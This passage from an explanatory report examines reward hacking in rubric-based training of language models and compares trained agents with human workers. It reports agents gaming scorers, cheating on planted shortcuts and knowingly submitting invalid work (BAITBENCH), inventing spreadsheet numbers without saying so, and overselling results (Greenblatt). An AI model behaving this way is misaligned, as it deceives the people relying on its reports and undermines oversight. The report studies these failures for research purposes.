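The method also marks some criteria as essential and gives zero reward to any answer that fails one of them. A policy therefore can't make up for a missing warning by satisfying easier criteria, as it can under an ordinary rubric. The method would not catch the dangerous advice about missed doses, because that advice fails no criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that applying a rubric more accurately does not make up for criteria missing from it.

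The Huawei researchers tested the scorer on 1,000 deliberately bad answers, including incomplete ones and ones designed to trick it:

| | With the program | Without the program | With the program, but correct values and images visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 95.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Undeserved credit: no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Undeserved credit: plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
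| Undeserved credit: designed to trick the scorer | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

The program hardly changes the scorer's accuracy on ordinary answers, so a developer who measured only that would see no benefit. The benefit appears on the kinds of answer a policy might learn to produce. But the repaired scorer still gave undeserved credit in 18 per cent of the cases designed to trick it, and training could reinforce the tricks that still work.

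Models trained with the full method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded for the final answer alone. The comparison does not include training on an ordinary rubric, so it does not show how much the programs or the essential criteria contributed. The benchmarks cover questions about images, charts and documents, most of which have known answers, whereas a story contains few values a program could check.

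### Penalising faults and adding new criteria

Rubrics mostly reward answers for including things, so one remedy is to make the judge look for faults. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this for research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had a language model extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan. For each criterion, the judge lists any general guidelines that the relevant part of the plan breaks, such as those against vague proposals, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. The plan earns credit for a criterion only if the list is empty. In their early experiments, this gave better-grounded scores than asking the judge for a score directly.

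Their early plans also grew much longer during training, so they strictly limited the length of the finished plan but not of the reasoning before it. Such a limit stops a policy from earning credit just by writing more, but halving the length limit in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* hardly improved how well medical answers suited the person asking.

General guidelines still miss faults that nobody thought of in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) looks for such faults at every training step. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy, and the other comes from the starting model or the previous version of the policy. The language model turns any important difference that the prompt's human-written rubric misses into a new weighted criterion. After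 removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric.

Comparing the two replies to the dizzy patient could produce the criterion "Does not advise doubling a dose", and the long reply would then lose credit. This works only if the model making the comparison identifies doubling a dose as dangerous. If it rates the long reply higher for its extra detail, it may add a criterion that rewards the mistake. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, but their proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are correct.

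They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 general prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares its answers with another model's. Longer answers tend to win such comparisons, so the benchmark also reports a win rate adjusted for length:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Same, plus a fixed set of general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
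| Same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Same, plus new criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The new criteria raised the win rate by about 8 points, or by 2 to 4 points after adjusting for answer length. The human-written rubrics alone produced no gain on the adjusted measure. Most of the apparent progress on this benchmark therefore came with longer answers. On GPQA-Diamond, where longer answers earn no extra credit, accuracy was 36.2 per cent with the human-written rubrics and 37.6 to 38.1 per cent with the added criteria.

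*DR Tulu* uses a similar method to train a model that searches for sources and writes cited reports. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes criteria from what it finds. At each training step, it reads the policy's latest reports and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, a policy can improve its citation score by copying passages word for word from its sources, and a new negative criterion can penalise this. Removing the criteria added during training lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training continued. The method also worked with a weaker judge. When the policy's own starting model wrote the criteria and marked reports against them, 1,000 steps of training raised the average score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with OpenAI's models. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours, or about ten weeks on 16 GPUs.

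To limit the amount of marking, *DR Tulu* keeps the added criteria on which the policy's answers differ most. These criteria give GRPO the clearest signal, but the policy may also be learning to exploit them. Yang and colleagues tested a related method that gives such criteria more weight in a fixed rubric. Late in medical training, it averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training and 30.1 for dropout. The gap between it and ordinary training is small enough to be due to chance, and nobody has compared the two methods on a rubric that keeps changing.

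Newer methods train the model that writes the criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates it alongside the policy within each training step, so that the criteria become more demanding as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches to updating it only when the policy's answers keep receiving nearly identical rewards. Both respond to answers the policy has already produced, so training may reward a fault for some time before a criterion penalises it. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's weaknesses before training begins. Developers could combine this with later updates, since no simulation is likely to anticipate everything a policy will do.

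### A critic trained to find errors

Checking every claim in a long answer takes a lot of work, and checking a few at random misses most errors. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to pick out the claim most likely to be wrong, which an outside validator then checks. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy, the model that wrote the answer, gets 0. If the claim is right, the rewards are reversed. An answer is fully correct only if it passes every possible check, so with a perfect critic, one check would in principle be enough to tell whether the answer is fully correct.

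Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies, with a validator that checked claims against Wikipedia. Before training, Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies contained about 34 claims, of which 12 were wrong, so checking one at random would have found an error about 35 per cent of the time. After training, there were about 27 claims with 3 errors, and that chance fell to 11 per cent. A critic that targets likely errors therefore becomes more valuable as the policy improves.

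| Training for eight-sentence biographies | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| General reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| Check every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Trained critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic has to keep training as the policy changes. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-4B, a policy trained against a frozen critic got 82.5 per cent of its claims right, slightly more than the 81.7 per cent with a critic that kept training. But it did so by producing fewer claims, with 17.8 correct ones per biography instead of 21.6. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent as the policy adapted, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39 per cent.

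The validator matters even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct claims fell slightly below that of the untrained model. They expect the method to extend to stories and scientific writing, but no reference like Wikipedia can settle whether a story's ending is weak. If another language model judged the ending, the policy could learn to exploit that model's errors. The reward also doesn't reflect how many errors an answer contains, since a biography with one mistake and one with ten both earn 0 if the critic finds a mistake.

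### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Measured effect | Main cost | Remaining weakness | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the proxy's prompt | About 35% of the achievable gain | About 3,000 expert grades for stories | Little gain after the first update; no better than the original prompt for research plans | A stronger model |
| Fine-tune the proxy on new critiques | 80–100% of the achievable gain | Thousands of expert critiques | Training became unstable in the cheaper story runs | A stronger model |
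| Drop criteria at random | Up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, late in training | Almost none | Peak barely changes; missing criteria stay missing | A stronger model |
| Check criteria by program and make some essential | 0.8–1.7 points more than rewarding the final answer alone | Detailed rubrics and a trained judge | Needs values that a program can check | Mostly known answers |
| List faults and limit length | Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals | A judge's review of every criterion | No test of whether the plans work | Human experts |
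| Add criteria during training | 2–4 points in length-adjusted win rate; up to 2 points for cited reports | Extra model calls at every step | Faults can earn rewards before a criterion covers them | Language models |
| Train a critic | 88.9% of claims correct, against 86.7% when checking every claim | A second model and a validator | Useless without a reliable validator | Wikipedia and program tests |

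The effects are on different scales, so they can't be ranked against one another. No one has tested all these repairs on the same task or shown how well they work together. Dropout and new criteria seem complementary, because dropout weakens shortcuts in the existing rubric and new criteria fill its gaps.

### Tests against people and later outcomes

The repairs tested on facts and known answers have some outside check on their results. For open-ended work, the evidence comes almost entirely from grades given by language models. This is a serious limitation, because a repair could raise a stronger model's grades without making the answers better in anyone else's view. Even where experts wrote the test criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a model usually grades the answers against them.

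The study by Goel and colleagues is the main exception. Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing research plans from Qwen3-30B before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70 per cent of the research goals and considered its plans sounder and more likely to lead to good results. They also approved 84 per cent of the criteria that the language model had extracted from papers. This is good evidence that training on rubrics can lead a model to produce open-ended work that experts prefer. It is weaker evidence that the two safeguards help, because the experts compared the trained model with its starting point, not with a model trained without the safeguards.

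The experts also judged only the written plans, which Goel and colleagues did not carry out. The study could therefore have missed a drop in ratings like the one Si and colleagues saw when researchers carried out a language model's ideas.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether chatbot users will give a reply a "Love" reaction, and compares its score with users' later behaviour. Across ten versions of the chatbot, changes in the score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave that reaction. A developer could therefore use the score to block a version that users would like less. But the outcome is the same kind of reaction that the reward model learned to predict, so the correlation does not show that the replies were accurate or useful. Slower outcomes, such as whether users keep coming back, were much harder to predict.

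## How trained agents differ from human workers

Employers also have to judge work by measures that capture only part of it, and economists have long studied how workers respond. Some of their findings apply to trained models, but others depend on things a model lacks, such as a career to lose.

### When a fixed wage works best

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output. They argue that most jobs combine several tasks, and a bonus for the one that the employer can measure draws effort away from the rest. Opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores likewise expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing while drilling the basic skills that standardised exams cover. Wang and Huang adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training.

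In the model, the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus equal to a rate α times the measured result, and the worker decides how much effort to put into each task. Most earlier models assumed that people dislike all work, but this one assumes that they will work willingly up to some limit without a bonus.

Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus for finishing on time is then zero. Suppose the contractor willingly works 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and will divide them however the homeowner asks. If a week's work is worth $100 × √(hours on detail × hours on speed), an even split is worth $2,000. Even a tiny bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends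 every hour on speed. The work is then worth nothing, even if the bonus leads the contractor to work more hours.

The result is this stark because an hour costs the contractor the same on either task. A more general version of the model gives the best bonus rate, when the measure is reliable, as:

α = B₁ − s × B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and s is the effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and s is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If B₂ is 3 instead, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured task. But if work on one task makes the other easier, s is negative. With B₁ and B₂ at 1 and s at −0.5, the best rate is 1.5. A partial score is therefore most useful when the qualities it leaves out tend to improve along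 with those it covers.

A noisy measure lowers the best incentive rate further for workers who dislike an uncertain income. A model has no income, so this reason for weak incentives does not apply to it, but the contractor result holds even for people who do not mind risk.

Giving every answer to a prompt the same reward is the closest equivalent in training to a fixed wage. All the GRPO advantages are then zero, so the policy doesn't change. In practice, a developer can leave hard-to-measure tasks out of reinforcement learning and rely on what the model learned from pretraining and imitation. The good work the model already does corresponds to the effort a contractor gives without a bonus.

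An employee on a fixed wage can keep learning from practice and from colleagues, but a model that receives equal rewards for everything it produces does not change at all. Whether equal rewards are wise therefore depends on whether training would otherwise improve the model's work. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges who saw no rubric usually preferred the starting model, so by their standards the developers would have done better not to train it. For research plans, experts usually preferred Goel and colleagues' trained model, so equal rewards would have prevented a real improvement.

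Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise employers to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. This is harder with a single network, because rewards for one kind of task change how it does the others. The small model that Yin and colleagues trained only on maths problems also got better at conversation, but other side effects may be unwelcome.

Another remedy, restricting what the agent can do, carries over more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should rely more on restrictions, such as limits on private business during working hours, when performance is hard to measure. Similarly, a KL penalty or a length limit in training rules out some ways of raising the score without the scorer having to recognise them.

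### How people respond to a measure

In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils in her geography classes the answers to questions on a statewide test of basic skills. She did it to improve her own performance rating, according to a newspaper report that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite. Giving out answers raises scores without teaching the skills, much as a generic sentence can satisfy a rubric criterion without containing the required content.

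People also adjust to who is judging them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 images of daily life. They told about half that a graduate student would grade the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent for its image, based on how interesting, effortful and accurate it was. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions.

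| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from the graduate students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more, by 27.8 per cent of a standard deviation, and spent less time writing. Whether their work was worse depends on whether length is adjusted for. ChatGPT gave their captions lower grades, but human graders gave them slightly higher ones. Both favoured longer captions. Almog and colleagues estimate that the 22 extra characters should have added about 0.22 points to the human grade, but it rose by only 0.10. After adjusting for length, they found that quality was lower by 12.1 to 20.5 per cent of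 a standard deviation, depending on the grader and the grading method.

The adjustment for length is open to question, because the choice of judge changed how much people wrote. Without it, human graders gave slightly higher grades to captions whose writers had been told that an AI would judge them. Some of that advantage came from pasted text, which the human graders preferred. Pasting probably indicates help from a chatbot or another outside tool. When Almog and colleagues looked at pasted and unpasted captions separately, the human grades no longer differed significantly between the two groups of writers.

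Both groups had the same criteria and the same chance of a bonus, so the difference came from what they believed about the judge. Pride may be part of the reason, since participants who expected a human judge said a high score would make them happier (4.41 out of 5, against 4.09 in the other group). They also changed their behaviour before anyone could have ranked their captions, whereas a policy in training changes only after it receives grades.

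Employers have a strong reason to use AI judges anyway. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with graduate students.

### Pay addresses a person, but a reward changes the model

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) note in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that human workers have their own preferences, so an employer has to give them a reason, such as a bonus, to put its interests first. The designer of an AI agent chooses the agent's goal, so in principle their interests don't have to conflict. A conflict arises because the reward the designer specifies differs from what people value.

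According to Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), profit shares and fines work through self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Developers could perhaps make agents care about money, but that might create the conflicts of interest that such incentives are meant to solve.

A worker can go back to old habits when a bonus ends, but training changes the probabilities of a model's answers, and by construction that change remains after the rewards stop. There is limited evidence on whether training on rewards also makes a model more inclined to exploit loopholes in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports one comparison between related models on a benchmark of tasks that involve tools. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained much more heavily with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 per cent. The survey calls this suggestive.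 V3 had also gone through some reinforcement learning, so the comparison is between two training recipes. R1-Zero learned from mechanical checks, so the result is weak evidence about rubrics or reward models.

Experiments that train a model to cheat provide more direct evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites one in which models that learned to exploit low-stakes loopholes went on to exploit new ones and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ways.

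Incentives can change people too. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment by David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval in which monitoring above a certain threshold reduced effort. This fits the idea that close supervision crowds out pride in the work. But an employer cannot directly adjust a worker's inclinations after every task, as training can with a model.

Kolt also argues that pay targets the wrong problem. He writes that human agents often fail through disloyalty, and AI agents through lack of competence, as when a customer service agent gets a company's policy wrong in an unfamiliar situation. But the more recent *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted invalid shortcuts in machine learning tasks and found that seven leading agents cheated in 57.1 per cent of runs. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid, and in those cases knowing more about the task would not have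 prevented the cheating. Instructions that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The tasks were artificial, with only three kinds of shortcut, and comparing the agents with employees would require knowing how often people take the same shortcuts.

### More graded attempts than a career holds

An employee who received a grade every working day for 40 years, at 250 days a year, would collect 10,000 grades. DeepSeek graded about 5.3 million answers while training R1-Zero, equivalent to 530 such careers. If a trick that fools the grader turns up by chance once in 100,000 attempts, the employee has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it during a career. The model would produce it about 53 times in training even if its frequency never changed, and each success makes it more likely to appear again.

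These numbers describe training and do not show that models game their scores more than people do. People can find a trick without trial and error. The teacher in Greenville could see that giving out the answers would work, and employees can learn tricks from one another. But the extra attempts do let models discover quirks in a grader that nobody would think to look for. In the experiments with planted biases, Qwen3-4B had begun to exploit a hidden bonus for polite closings by step 68, although its only information about the bonus came from the total scores.

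### Filling the gaps in instructions

No contract covers everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons, including that people cannot foresee every event, that drafting takes effort, and that courts cannot verify some of what matters. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It has no terms for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten, but the parties did not intend to require delivery in the first case or payment in the second. Law and culture supply the missing terms, which are called implied terms.

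Rewards have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle the targets collecting points without finishing the race. A human player told to score well in a race would probably assume that finishing it mattered. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that flawed rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. They proposed research on AI that could fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms around an agreement.

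Today's language models have a much better start than the boat-racing system, because they have learned many of those norms from text. Developers build on these norms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares the desired model to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. Anthropic relies mainly on broad principles, because a model that follows specific rules mechanically may apply them badly in unforeseen situations. The company keeps firm rules for some high-stakes conduct.

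The agents in *BAITBENCH* submitted work they had recognised as invalid, which shows that an agent can know a norm without acting on it. A little direct evidence also suggests that people meet more of the needs that instructions leave out. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked people and agents to design a web page for a company. Two of the three people made pages that also worked on phones and tablets, while all the agents made pages that worked only on laptops. The people were experienced freelancers, and clients often expect pages to work on phones and tablets without asking for it. The result is only an illustration, because it comes from so few workers on a single task.

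People can also leave a gap in a contract on purpose and settle it later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare renegotiating a contract to repeatedly revising a reward, as Ye and Benton did when they updated their proxy with new critiques. But an employee who is unsure what a client wants can ask before doing the work, whereas a developer usually revises a reward after seeing what the policy has done with it. Deployed agents can ask questions too, and in the study by Wang and colleagues, one agent, Manus, often checked with users. Training can encourage useful questions only if someone or something answers them during training and the score reflects whether the questions helped.

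### Faults that come to light later

An employee can lose a job, a promotion or a good reference over a fault that nobody noticed at the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe relational contracts, which rest on this kind of threat. The penalty for a breach may be the loss of a valuable relationship.

In the earlier example of a report with a mistake in its analysis, attempting to repair the mistake earned 0.52 on average, while hiding it earned 0.64 if the evaluator caught it 20 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the mistakes that get past the evaluator come to light a year later, 8 per cent of all hidden mistakes are discovered this way. Attempting the repair then becomes the better choice if the author's penalty for this later discovery is more than 1.5 on the same scale, a little less than the reward for two good reports. Losing a job would usually be a much larger penalty than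 that.

In training, the reward has already changed the policy by the time someone discovers the mistake. The discovery affects the model only if developers use it in another round of training, and by then they may find it hard to tell which rewards encouraged the behaviour.

This argument rests on incentives, and it applies less to some employees than to others. Someone who plans to leave next month, or whose part in a project nobody can trace, has less to fear from flaws being discovered late. Late discoveries can also put pressure on the company that made the model, since its customers can leave. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o four days after releasing it. But the company then has to turn the complaint into a better score or test, so it faces the original problem of measuring quality again.

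### The same fault in every copy

A developer can copy a trained system as often as it likes, and one platform may serve billions of people, a point Kolt quotes from earlier work on loyalty in AI systems. Unlike a hundred employees, a hundred copies of a model all have the same habits, although chance and different instructions make the copies' answers vary.

Shared blind spots matter most when one copy of a model reviews another. If three reviewers each miss a certain fault 30 per cent of the time, all three miss it in 2.7 per cent of cases when their errors are independent, and in 30 per cent when they share a blind spot completely. Copies of a model probably fall somewhere in between. Greenblatt found that a second copy caught some of the first one's omissions but often accepted its flattering write-ups. Using models from different companies should help, though probably less than using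 unrelated people would. Jiang and colleagues found that switching models added little variety to the answers.

One advantage of shared weights is that a developer that manages to correct a bad habit in a model can update every copy it runs, whereas a firm has to retrain its staff one by one.

### Would an employer keep such a worker?

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt writes that he would call a colleague "pathologically dishonest" if they oversold their work, played down problems and fairly often cheated, as the models did in his use. He adds that traits which go together in people may not go together in AI systems. For example, he found that when asked, the models typically admitted at once that they had not followed all the instructions, whereas a colleague who had concealed unfinished work might well lie about it. Calling a model dishonest may therefore describe its reports accurately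 but predict its other behaviour badly.

The comparison may also make people look better than they are. Job candidates prepare for interviews much as developers tune models for tests. Employees bluff their managers, and senior executives are often surrounded by people who agree with them. People probably cheat on assignments less often than current agents do, but they also take more care not to get caught, so employers see only some of the cheating.

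Developers can correct a model in ways that employers cannot correct a worker. They can put it in the same situation a thousand times, compare its behaviour with and without supervision, and test a retrained version before it does any real work. This is a good reason to expect the more visible faults to diminish, but a weaker reason for optimism about open-ended work, where developers have to recognise a fault before they can train against it.

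Organisations staffed by reasonably honest people still drift from their original purposes, and agents could speed up that drift if they work much faster than people. But large organisations already get a lot done quickly by employing many people, so speed alone may not create a new kind of problem.

An employer might fire a person who behaved like Greenblatt's models but keep using the models because they are cheap and quick to put to work. Continued use shows that an agent is worth its price, which is a lower standard than being trustworthy. Determining whether agents are less honest than employees would require measuring how often people oversell their work or cheat on the same hard tasks with equally little supervision.

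### People and agents on the same tasks

The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison. They chose 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and hired three qualified freelancers for each. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. This gave 48 human attempts and 64 agent attempts. Programs checked the results at several points in each task.

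People and agents followed much the same steps, but the agents wrote programs for almost everything, including visual design. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39.

Some agents hid their failures. One could not read the figures in scanned bills, so it put plausible invented numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble with company reports that the user had supplied and searched the web for other copies. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may reinforce such behaviour when it rewards producing an output without checking its quality, but they did not test this. When they showed the agent how a person had done the bill task, it read the bills one at a time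 and completed the spreadsheet correctly. This suggests that the agent first failed because of limited ability, but that does not explain why it presented invented numbers as real.

The human results include some help from AI, because the freelancers could use any tools and used AI in 24.5 per cent of their attempts. Those who used it for particular steps were 24.3 per cent faster than those who worked without it. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7 per cent slower, partly because they had to check and correct the result, though they may also have been less skilled.

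A later benchmark, *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), found that at every difficulty level, 20 experts who could use agents as tools met more of the rubric criteria for office tasks than agents working alone. This shows that adding an expert to an agent helps, but not how experts and agents compare when each works alone.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 larger projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the same brief and files, and three human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

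The evaluators gave an overall verdict because rubrics had not worked well in early trials. An agent's work, especially in design, could satisfy the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, so the problem of missing criteria also arises in work that somebody had paid for. Evaluators agreed with each other on 94.4 per cent of the overall verdicts. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, which is long enough to notice a missing file but perhaps not a subtle error in an analysis.

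In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects acceptably. Across the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7 per cent and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 per cent. One video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Most of these failures look like a lack of skill rather than attempts to game a score, since a client would reject such work at a glance.

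Agents' skill has improved quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement reported in November 2026 that the model scored 41.3 per cent on Mazeika and colleagues' index at a high effort setting, while the other models in the same table scored between 17.9 and 21.3 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues did not measure how often a second professional would match the first, so the score does not show how agents compare with the average freelancer. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, where an agent would most need to ask questions and notice unstated expectations.

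Neither study isolates the effect of reward, because the people and agents also differed in eyesight, tools and work experience. Developers also change many things besides the reward between one model and the next. A better test would train copies of one model on different scores for the same task, pay groups of people according to those same scores, and compare how much the unscored parts of the work got worse for the models and for the people.
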